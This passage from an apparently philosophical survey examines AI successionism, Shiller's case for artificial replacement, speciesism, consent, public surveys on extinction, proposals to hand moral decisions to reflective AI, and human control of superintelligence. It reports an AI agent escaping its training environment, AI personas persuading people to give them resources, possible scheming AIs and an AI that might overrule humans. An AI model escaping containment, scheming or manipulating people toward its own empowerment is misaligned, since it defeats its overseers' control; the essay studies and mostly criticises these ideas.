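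One guest, a biologist, told Samuel over drinks that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make it through. Another, a researcher from a major AI company, didn't mind if nobody made it through. He thought the human spirit would live on because the AIs had been trained on human writing. But a library also preserves human writing, and the same reasoning would let it replace its readers.

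Samuel says successionism is no longer a fringe view. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes, says few people hold it but that they occupy positions of great influence. The symposium can't show how common the belief is, since Faggella chose the guests, and not all of them agreed with him. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that Faggella doesn't think the view is common either. Nor do the leaders of the industry all favour it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. (A handover could also leave humans alive but no longer making the main decisions, which raises separate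 questions.)

Kulveit argues that the idea of AI as humanity's rightful heir is appealing because it eases the discomfort of building something dangerous. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think well of themselves. They may be sad that machines will outdo them, and afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. The idea relieves all of this by letting them see themselves as heroes and humanity's loss as progress. Kulveit therefore expects such ideas to spread whether or not they are true, and suggests that people be wary of any solution that makes them feel heroic.

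One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a similar essay about believers in AI risk. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several examples. His account is plausible, and it gives us reason to discount the confidence of people who build AI for a living. But humans also have an interest in believing that nobody should replace them, so suspicion of motives can't settle whether AI should replace humans.

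### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for succession comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, who concludes that humanity would be doing "the good and decent thing" by replacing itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with everything that gives human lives value, including consciousness, love and creativity.
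2. Those minds could have much better lives than humans, and use fewer resources.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Humans have no special value that would be lost and that would justify keeping them.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a low cost to the people now alive.
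6. Therefore, once such minds are possible, people should bring about human extinction and devote the resources to artificial minds.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humans would die out because each generation had fewer children or none, and the last of them would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether refusing to be replaced would be wrong, and says that nobody should stop anyone from having natural children. Faggella has described a successor as far above humans as humans are above rodents, which sounds like a claim to higher moral status. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires only that the successors have better lives than humans do.

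### Whether the successors would have what matters

Shiller says he can't properly defend the first premise, but offers a short argument for it in a footnote. Neurons seem to control what people do, and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do. If engineers put enough artificial neurons together in the right way, the result should behave like a person, and there would be considerable pressure to think it also had feelings like a person's.

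This argument is reasonable for copies of brains, but AI developers aren't building those. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently clever information processing, AI successors will have it automatically. But if it comes with only a few kinds, the machines that displace humans may not be conscious, and Alexander thinks that outcome might be a total loss.

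He would also want a successor to consist of distinct individuals, although he admits it isn't obvious whether many copies of one system would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He would want it to care about art, science and philosophy, too. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them, but it would have no use for music. Music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimization for one goal could remove it.

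The argument can hold even if we don't know whether machines would be conscious. Suppose a world of machines would be a thousand times as valuable as a human one if the machines were conscious and worthless if they weren't. Someone who maximizes expected value would replace humanity if the chance that they were conscious was above one in a thousand. But the same person should also consider how little value would be lost by waiting. If the future lasts a billion years, spending a thousand years studying consciousness first loses about a millionth of it. The delay is worth it if it raises the chance of a good outcome by even one percentage point. So people who care only about the quantity of value have a strong reason not to hurry, unless they expect delay to be dangerous. Kulveit adds that humanity is far from the limits of its wisdom. A wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over the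 world, which would be very different from losing it in a race between companies.

The second premise is easier to accept. Shiller considers the objection that imperfection gives human lives their depth. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless, but he argues that evolution is unlikely to have given people exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more. If some failure is good for a mind, its designers could include it, even neurotic insecurity that ruins relationships. He also thinks that perfecting human beings would be harder than starting afresh, and that even perfect humans would need farmland.

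### From better lives to replacement

Shiller derives the third premise from a duty that most people accept, which is not to enrich ourselves now by wrecking the climate for people in 2200. Yet a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people of 2200 would owe their existence to the policy that ruined their world. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Shiller infers that it is wrong to choose a future with less well-being when one with more was available. On that principle, people should choose a future with more well-being whenever doing so requires little sacrifice from them, and a future of happy machines would have more well-being than a human one.

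He also argues that nearly every policy does some harm in the far future, so people who gave no weight to future benefits could hardly do anything. That is true, but people can give future benefits some weight without giving them enough to justify extinction.

Another explanation of the climate case avoids Shiller's conclusion. Perhaps each generation owes the next the conditions for a decent life, whoever its members turn out to be. This duty would rule out wrecking the climate but still allow people to have human children, even if machines could have been happier. A drawback is that it would also allow people to pass up enormous improvements once everyone has enough. Even so, this explanation is easier to believe than the claim that humanity is obliged to die out.

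Even if the third premise is true, it gives people a reason to create happy machines, not necessarily a reason to get rid of humans. Keeping humans conflicts with creating happy machines only if humans take up resources that the machines could use. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could live anywhere in the Solar System would gain almost nothing by having the planet to themselves. This is the reasoning behind Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to leave humans a small share of resources. Shiller allows that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, so the dispute is largely about how many humans there should be.

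Successionism also doesn't have to maximise anything. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* agrees that people should distrust any formula under which a uniform cloud of gas is the best possible world, but expects that some people will one day find a particular AI more compassionate and poetic than they are. This version avoids absurd formulas, but it gives an even weaker reason for anyone to disappear, because people who admire a neighbour for being kinder than they are don't usually conclude that he should replace them.

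### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The charge implies that favouring one's species is like favouring one's race. Shiller similarly says that such attachments lead to well-known biases.

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favoring humans and racism. He argued that racists rarely give "because he is black" as their whole reason. They usually add a false claim, such as that black people are lazy or stupid, because they feel the need for a further reason. "She is a human being" works as a reason on its own. Defenders of impartiality reply that the universe doesn't care about humans. Williams agreed, but pointed out that it doesn't care about happiness either. In his view, humans are neither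 important nor unimportant in cosmic terms, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to measure importance.

Williams imagined fair-minded, benevolent aliens who understand human history well and conclude that this part of the universe will improve only if they remove us. Even if they were right that this would make things better overall, he thought it would make sense to ask a human who supported them, "Which side are you on?" Peter Singer replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people have always asked this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to silence anyone who doubts their own side.

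Alexander also imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, which humans might be able to stop with a trick. He bets that even Page would support the humans, but he doesn't think this is because humans are special. He argues that Native Americans weren't racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and that they had a right to life, liberty and property. This seems a better explanation than Williams's, since it would apply equally if the fleet were human and the victims were aliens.

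In both cases the aliens attack living people, so neither tests the preference on its own. Suppose instead that the aliens offer everyone a comfortable old age in return for having no more children, so that happier aliens can settle here. Humans could surely refuse. Icelanders who want there to be Icelanders in 500 years aren't bigots, even if Danes would be happier on the same land. They would be bigots if they let a Danish visitor bleed to death because he wasn't Icelandic. Similarly, people can want humanity to continue without discounting the pain of any machine that turned out to feel it. The speciesism charge is right that such pain shouldn't be discounted, but it gives humans no reason to let others replace them.

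Nina Panickssery defends this sort of partiality in *Why I am not a successionist*. She objects to AI succeeding humanity because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family, whom she would not sterilize or kill to make room for smarter and kinder people. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify, and she would accept gradual change in which each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She thinks the evolution of chimpanzees into humans was acceptable, but that it would have been different if the chimpanzees had farmed llamas, and the llamas had become wise and good, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and taken over.

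Panickssery says the preference is hardwired, and a commenter replied that he also has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to resist. The commenter is right that being hardwired doesn't justify a preference. A better defence of loving one's family is that one shares a life with them, but that doesn't easily extend to humans in the year 3000, who will be strangers. It may still cover them if they continue our languages, cities and unfinished arguments. Machines could continue some of those too, so this defence is strongest against successors that would continue nothing, like Land's.

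### Consent and the cost to the living

Shiller's fifth premise is that humanity could end without much sacrifice. That may be true of people's comfort. But many people badly want grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and on a desire theory of well-being the end of the human line would be bad for them even if they felt no grief, whereas a hedonist would count only the grief. Shiller can reply that these desires are small compared with the well-being of all future generations, and he is probably right if adding up well-being settles the question.

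The lives of the last humans might also lose some of their meaning. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many projects depend on the belief that people will live on after us. A cancer researcher would lose motivation if she knew that the world would end soon after her death. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that if this collective afterlife needs only human-like lives, artificial offspring could provide it, and creating them could make our own lives more meaningful. This would help a poet who hoped for readers in later centuries more than it would help the cancer researcher, because there would be no patients left to cure.

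Kulveit objects to AI succession on grounds of legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks succession would in practice come about mainly by force or trickery. He also says that people now alive have no right to end a story for which countless ancestors suffered. This second argument is less convincing, because those ancestors wanted many things that their descendants rightly dropped, such as converting people of other faiths.

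Shiller avoids force, but without it his plan would only shrink the human population unless everyone agreed. If everyone may have natural children, people who reject his argument will have them, and a single community that kept doing so could keep humanity going forever. Extinction would require someone to overrule the people who refused. Persuasion wouldn't necessarily be better than force, since Kulveit observes that some AI personas already get people to give them resources and campaign for their rights. If machines persuaded people to step aside, it would be hard to know whether they had given good reasons or had merely become good at persuasion.

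One of Panickssery's commenters thinks most people could also come to believe sincerely, after reflection, that having an unenhanced child is a form of abuse. She worries about that possibility too, because a minority would lose the freedom to have unenhanced children even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, whose dignity admits no equivalent. Faggella's torch has only a price, since it matters only for the flame and anyone with a better torch may throw it away. If persons have dignity as a status, nobody may kill or deceive them to make room for better minds. But only persons who exist have dignity, so people insult no one by choosing not to have children. Artificial persons would also have dignity, and they would need it, because by Shiller's reasoning they too should make way as soon as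 someone could design better minds.

### Whether succession is extinction

In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the philosopher Émile Torres calls the wish for posthumans to replace humanity "pro-extinctionist." Unlike the pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humans to disappear without a successor, the people Torres describes want posthumans to take over. Torres considers this group more dangerous because some of its members are among the most powerful people in technology.

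The label fits Shiller, who writes that we should "engineer our extinction". It fits less well when critics apply it to anyone who hopes people will change a great deal. In a 2017 blog post, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the merger would be extinction too, since people would have to become digital beings. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* holds that uploaded minds would be different enough from us to count as a new species.

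A species can end without anybody dying. If a woman survives uploading with her memories and friendships intact, as Bostrom thinks she could survive becoming posthuman, calling her a new species doesn't show that she has lost anything. If she doesn't survive, a copy has replaced her, and calling that a merger hides the replacement. The Nation's question about who would own the computers seems more pressing, because the owner could turn her off.

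Alexander doubts that many people will merge with AI. He compares it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could have done but which was always a terrible idea. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects the human part to be equally useless by the time technology can join a brain to an AI, so a merger wouldn't save people from falling behind.

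### What the public thinks of human extinction

Successionists rarely ask the people they would replace for their views. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. To find out how bad, they asked participants to compare three outcomes from a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Someone thinking mainly of the victims will see a bigger gap between the first two outcomes, while someone thinking of humanity's lost future will see a bigger gap between the last two.

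The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question. The table shows the percentage who thought the second gap was bigger, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | 1,251 British adults | 855 American adults |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills humans | 23 | 19 |
| It kills zebras | 44 | 35 |
| It leaves humans unable to have children | 47 | 29 |
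| It kills humans, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| It kills humans, and survivors would go on to a utopia | 77 | 67 |

The version in which people can't have children comes closest to Shiller's proposal, although he would let them choose. More of the British participants noticed the loss of the species when nobody died. The difference was in the same direction among American participants, but it was not statistically significant.

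Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese people about human extinction within the next hundred years. Between 66 and 70 per cent in each of three samples (185 and 251 Americans, 143 Chinese) said it would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most had imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. Participants considered a painless extinction less bad, but on average still bad. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when the other American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

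These results count against successionism less than they seem to, because neither study asked about replacement by AI. The strongest reasons Coleman and colleagues' participants gave were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. A gentle succession might avoid the pain and preserve much of the progress, and whether it violated the duty to future generations would depend on whether machines could count as a future generation. Schubert and colleagues described a human utopia and told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the answers don't show whether people minded losing humanity or losing its knowledge and culture. There is also some evidence against the idea that more good lives always make a better world. Schubert and colleagues' American participants were close to undecided on whether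 the world improves when a happy person comes into existence, with an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

A better test would describe a painless end to human births and vary only what came next: an empty planet, machines that felt nothing, or happy machines that remembered us. If people disliked the happy machines almost as much as the empty planet, they would care about humans in particular.

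## Handing moral decisions to reflective AI

Humans could survive in comfort and still leave the important decisions to wiser machines. Someone who rejects successionism might accept this, much as a patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut. But the patient and the surgeon already agree on the aim. Letting machines choose the aim as well is a bigger step. They might decide, for example, how many minds the galaxy should contain or what people owe to wild animals.

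### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal programmers should give the first superintelligence. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A does what he said but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would make if he knew better his "volition".

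The AI would do something similar for humanity as a whole, predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Knowing more is not always enough. Fred, for example, might decide to kill Steve out of hatred, even though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. New facts about Steve might not stop him, but becoming the person he wants to be would. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would consider how strong and settled those wishes were. A firm wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

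These predictions become less reliable when people's future wishes are hard to foresee, contradict one another, or would make no sense to them now. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a doubtful prediction should count for more as a reason to stop something than as a reason to start it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. (Within two days of writing this, he was no longer sure that the rule belonged in the AI's initial design.)

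Eliezer Yudkowsky decided against giving the AI a list of good values because a list written today would preserve today's mistakes. Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and he asks which of our own normal practices will look as bad to later generations. He also asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Telling them to program in the correct values would be useless, since they would program in their own. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's wishes, so he thinks he should do the same. The result would only be a starting point. The AI would find out what people wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

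Handing moral decisions to a reflective AI avoids locking in today's values, but somebody still has to choose how to extrapolate from them. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable methods might lead to different futures, and that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, because programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge could say no for bad reasons, as someone from 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000 because of interracial marriage.

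### The argument for a hand-off

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should find out what is right, if anything is, and make most high-stakes decisions accordingly. Bentham's Bulldog is the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted an AI to find out what humans would want, and saw it as an advantage that humanity would never turn its destiny over to an external god.

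He argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because evolution shaped humans without regard to morality while developers can aim for compassion and honesty. They could also be far more intelligent, which would help with problems such as dividing up the resources of space. And they could be faster, which matters if some dangers require a response before any human can think of one.

AIs' intelligence and speed are good reasons to let them choose the means. A government facing an engineered plague would want a quick and clever deputy, but wouldn't need the deputy to decide whose lives mattered. The case for letting AIs choose the ends depends mainly on their virtue, for which the evidence is weaker. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already nicer than people and says he would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were more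 coherent. But a chatbot gives up nothing by being kind in conversation, so its kindness is weak evidence of how it would use power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training.

Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of world. An optimal world follows the right values, a compromise world follows a compromise among reasonable moral views, and an unguided world, much like the present one, follows no particular moral view. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one. He expects a successful hand-off of moral decisions to AI to lead to the optimal world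 if there are moral facts and to the compromise world if there aren't. Without a hand-off, he expects the unguided world.

These figures are so low because plausible moral theories disagree sharply about the best future. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists think a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose the same resources could support either 1 billion people with a welfare of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. For a totalist, the smaller population has only 1 per cent of the value of the larger. But if the critical level is 10, the smaller population has a value of 90 billion and the larger one has a value of minus 90 trillion, so a critical-level theorist would consider the totalist's preferred future a catastrophe.

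The low value assigned to a compromise is harder to accept. If supporters of two moral theories could divide the galaxies equally, each side might get about half of what it wanted, far more than a tenth. The guess of a tenth is plausible only if one theory's ideal is often another's disaster, and even then the two sides could bargain. The figures would also justify enormous risks. If an optimal world is worth 100 and an unguided one 1, a hand-off with a 2 per cent chance of reaching the optimal world would have a higher expected value than human control, even if failure meant extinction. Some failures would be worse than extinction, though, such as a galaxy full of suffering. Bentham's Bulldog fears that outcome under human control too, because people might ignore the welfare of digital minds.

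He doesn't recommend taking such a gamble. Before AIs take over most critical decisions, he wants them to have:

- strong evidence in their favour that they are not secretly scheming;
- real skill at philosophy, including a willingness to hold moral views that people don't;
- openness to changing their values;
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
- immense cognitive superiority over humans;
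- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company.

He also wants a period in which humans make the major decisions in consultation with AI. If the hand-off comes early, he would like a legal process that lets humans take power back.

Skill at philosophy may be the hardest of these to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at it than the best humans. But ethics has no established list of correct answers to check against, and philosophers could mistake persuasiveness for wisdom. It also seems odd to rely on human judges when part of the case for a hand-off is that humans would reject the AIs' conclusions. He could reply that people often recognize a good argument and ignore it, like those who decide that eating meat is wrong and go on eating it. But this reply only covers arguments that people can follow, and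 human judges couldn't assess an argument they were unable to understand.

### If the machines reach alien conclusions

Suppose AIs pass all these tests and then conclude that humans should eliminate nearly all wilderness because wild animals suffer so much. Most people would be appalled. Whether they should accept the conclusion depends partly on what morality is.

Moral realists believe that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If the AIs have discovered such a fact, people ought to act on it, however strange it seems. Bentham's Bulldog considers an environmentalist who cares about nature and doesn't care whether some other aim is objectively better. He replies that a true moral claim describes what she ought to care about, so she should change her preferences. He sets aside views on which moral facts give nobody any deep reason to act. His argument is persuasive if the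 AIs are right, but she may have only their word that they are.

She can reasonably treat the strangeness of the conclusion as evidence against it. Suppose she initially puts the chance that wilderness should be eliminated at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the AIs would reach that conclusion 99 per cent of the time if it were true and 1 per cent of the time if it were false. If they reach it, she should raise her estimate to only about 9 per cent. If a second group of equally reliable AIs independently agreed, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent. This supports another proposal by Bentham's Bulldog, that AIs from rival companies must agree on a plan before anyone carries it out. But those AIs would have learned from much the same human writing, so they might make the same mistakes.

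Moral facts wouldn't guarantee human safety either. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* contrasts the view it attributes to Hume, that desires are beyond rational criticism, with a Kantian view that the desires of rational beings eventually converge. But superintelligences might converge on a cosmic purpose, or a God, to which humans are irrelevant, and machines that started out friendly might then reluctantly set us aside.

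On idealized-preference views, what people ought to do depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. The AIs' conclusion would then be one that people would have reached themselves. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to a person who is about to drink poison without knowing it. She has a reason not to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew. But learning about the poison wouldn't change her other aims, whereas centuries of reflection might replace them all. As with the victims in Agar's film, a person's approval after changing that much is weak evidence that the change was good.

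Yudkowsky distinguishes between extrapolated wishes that people would readily accept on hearing the reasons, wishes they would accept only after a long education, and wishes that would remain incomprehensible to them. He could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". By that standard, people should give up wilderness only if they could come to understand why, or at least why they should trust whoever told them to. The abolition of slavery would have met this standard in 1800, because many people already understood the case for it.

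If there are no moral facts to discover, as anti-realists believe, the AIs' conclusion has no authority beyond the values they started from. Bentham's Bulldog would then want AIs to decide like a parliament whose members represent the views people would hold after reflection. The parliament might, for example, be 50 per cent totalists, 20 per cent critical-level theorists, and 30 per cent people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives. People who love wilderness might be outvoted, but that would not mean they were wrong to love it.

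Some people might still worry that reflection would make their values more consistent than they want. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people who think rationality requires consistency should welcome this, and that people who disagree should expect philosophically skilled AIs not to care about consistency either. The second claim doesn't follow, because developers might reward AIs for consistent arguments until the AIs valued consistency for its own sake. Without moral facts, it is unclear why philosophical skill would correct that. Many people also value consistency only up to a point, and wouldn't give up something they care about to get more of it.

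How far people should follow the machines therefore depends on which of these views is true. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking the AIs, once they have proved to be good philosophers. But an AI that had mistaken its own preferences for moral facts would also say that moral facts exist, so its answer would not reveal the mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also approves of Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, in which Anthropic hopes Claude will follow a "true, universal ethics" if one exists, and otherwise a consensus that could grow out of humanity's moral traditions. If neither exists, Claude should follow the ideals in the guidelines, as people committed to them would refine them.

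His best reply to people who dislike alien values is that such values will probably arise anyway. Values change over long periods, often in whatever direction helps them to spread. The only way to prevent this is to lock in today's values, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced theirs on every later society. This is a good reason not to expect our values to last for millions of years. But people who change their values by arguing with one another can object at every step, and they would lose that chance if machines took many steps at once.

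### Norms from elsewhere in the cosmos

If it makes sense to defer to wiser machines, it might also make sense to defer to wiser beings elsewhere. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. The universe may be infinite, or one of many, in which case it probably contains very advanced civilizations. We may be living in someone's simulation, or there may be a God. The host's members might share norms because advanced minds come to want similar things, or because they cooperate by predicting one another's choices, even without contact.

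Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect the norms of powerful beings. These beings might treat us according to how we behave. Their norms might also be part of what morality is, or we might owe them the respect a visitor owes to the rules of the house, even odd ones. If moral facts don't depend on anyone's agreement, beings who know far more than we do about everything else are likely to know more about morality too. Bostrom therefore thinks people should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and doesn't insist too much on its own way. He warns that it may be arrogant to demand that human norms prevail whatever the consequences.

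The religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon responds in *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) that the cosmic host functions as God. He considers it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. The comparison with God is fair, since Bostrom's definition includes divine beings. But believers usually think God deserves obedience for being good as well as powerful, and Bostrom's host need only be powerful. If Carlsmith's locusts took over most of the cosmos, their preferences would dominate it too, but that would not make those preferences right.

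The comparison with a visitor is also weak, because visitors have usually chosen to come and can ask about the rules. Nobody has told us the host's rules, and Bostrom accepts that its members may be in conflict. Advanced civilizations might also be hiding, or have no interest in us. The argument from superior knowledge is better, but it doesn't show what the host believes. In practice, it mainly supports humility and keeping options open until people know more. It could have a more dramatic effect on an AI that accepted it. Bostrom suggests that, in the extreme case, a superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Such an AI might be equally willing to overrule humans.

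### Whether self-government matters in itself

Some people would object to being ruled by AIs even if the AIs made better decisions about everything. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that having a say matters only because of the decisions it leads to. He points out that people already let elected representatives decide for them, that children can't vote, and that nobody would consult people who know nothing about cancer before choosing which treatments to develop.

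But voters can remove their representatives. Children grow up and get the vote, whereas humans under wiser machines might remain dependent forever. Patients let doctors judge which drug works best, but they expect to decide for themselves whether another month of life is worth the side effects.

Two countries could have the same excellent laws, even though the citizens of the first argued about them for years and then voted for them, while a machine that nobody can overrule issued them in the second. Many people would think that the citizens of the second country were missing something, even if they were just as happy, because nobody needed their agreement. This complaint is about dignity as status rather than well-being. If self-government matters only for its results, neither country is better than the other. In a similar example from Bostrom, parents who hope that their child will take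 over the family farm could inject a serum that would guarantee it, but they might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy.

It is harder to say how much self-government is worth. Bentham's Bulldog cites Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one, and argues that it would be worth taking away one person's vote to benefit billions of others. If that much welfare depended on humans giving up self-government, the value of self-government could hardly outweigh it. This is a reason not to give humans sole control, but it isn't a reason to give that control to the wisest AIs. Digital minds that can reason may have as much interest in governing themselves as humans do.

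Bentham's Bulldog partly agrees, since one of his preferred routes to a hand-off is to give digital minds political rights and let them eventually outnumber human voters. In an interview with Forethought, he also discussed elected AI representatives, such as a "President Claude". But giving digital minds the vote is very different from rule by the wise. If they get the vote because their interests count, they should get it whether or not they are good at philosophy, and a billion digital minds built to do accounting might vote as selfishly as humans. The company that designed them might also be able to decide how they voted.

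He also opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would only make Carlsen play worse. But the amateur and Carlsen both want to win, whereas people and AIs might disagree about what counts as winning. Vetoing an irreversible action would also often do no harm beyond delay, since people could change their minds later.

### Refusing to give up control

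On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. Constantin reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respected it.

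They seem to want more than protection against bad decisions. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If control mattered only as a safeguard against AIs with bad aims, perfect alignment would remove most of the need for it. Earlier that month, Altman had written that people "should always be in control of the future", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In 2017, by contrast, he suggested that humans might start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

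Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only after AIs had become immensely superior to humans, which is the situation that Altman and Brockman's limits are meant to prevent. If he is right that an unguided world has less than a hundredth of the value of the best one, never building superintelligence could be the worst mistake in history. Bostrom thinks the cosmic host would probably oppose delays that made it much more likely that superintelligence would never exist.

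But people who hand over control may not be able to get it back, so keeping it preserves the option to hand it over later. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human control is also dangerous, because humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He also doubts that human control could last, since competition would favour leaving decisions to AI, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment.

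Supporters of human control also need to say which humans they mean. If a few executives or officials controlled a superintelligence, most people might have no more say over the future than if it controlled itself. The Tribune reports that Altman has warned against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a few companies or countries, but limiting how intelligent AI may become would not by itself prevent that.

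## Futures in which humanity is not surpassed: the argument from dignity

Even if people keep control of the future, they could choose to turn their children into something other than human. Some religious and secular writers think this would be a loss even if everyone agreed to it and nobody suffered. They hope for a future of good human lives, in which people still grow old, need one another's help and raise children they didn't design. That future is an ethical end point too, because people can use it to decide which technologies to welcome or refuse.

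Pope Leo XIV gives the fullest recent defence of the argument from dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI that he signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later.

### What the pope wants to preserve

Leo XIV treats transhumanism and posthumanism as distinct views with shared assumptions, chiefly that technology is central and that people should try to transcend the human condition. In his account, transhumanists want to improve human abilities with medicine, devices and algorithms. Posthumanists question whether humans should be at the centre, and the more radical ones imagine humans, machines and the environment blending until humanity enters a new stage of evolution. This description conflates people who look forward to superhuman beings with critical posthumanists, who reject the idea that people are self-contained individuals. The pope partly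 agrees with the critical posthumanists, since he too thinks that people exist for relationships and not for self-sufficiency.

He objects less to the technology than to the outlook behind it. Once people regard the human being as something to perfect or surpass, he warns, they will find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful, less desirable or less worthy, and to demand sacrifices from the most vulnerable. The first view doesn't logically imply the second, because a surgeon can want to cure blindness without thinking that blind people matter less. But the first has led to the second before, in the coercive eugenics programmes that governments ran in the last century. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* also condemns those programmes, and concludes that governments should leave such choices to individuals. The pope's warning applies well to Faggella, who imagines a successor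 as far above humans as humans are above rodents, but less well to a woman who takes a drug to improve her own memory.

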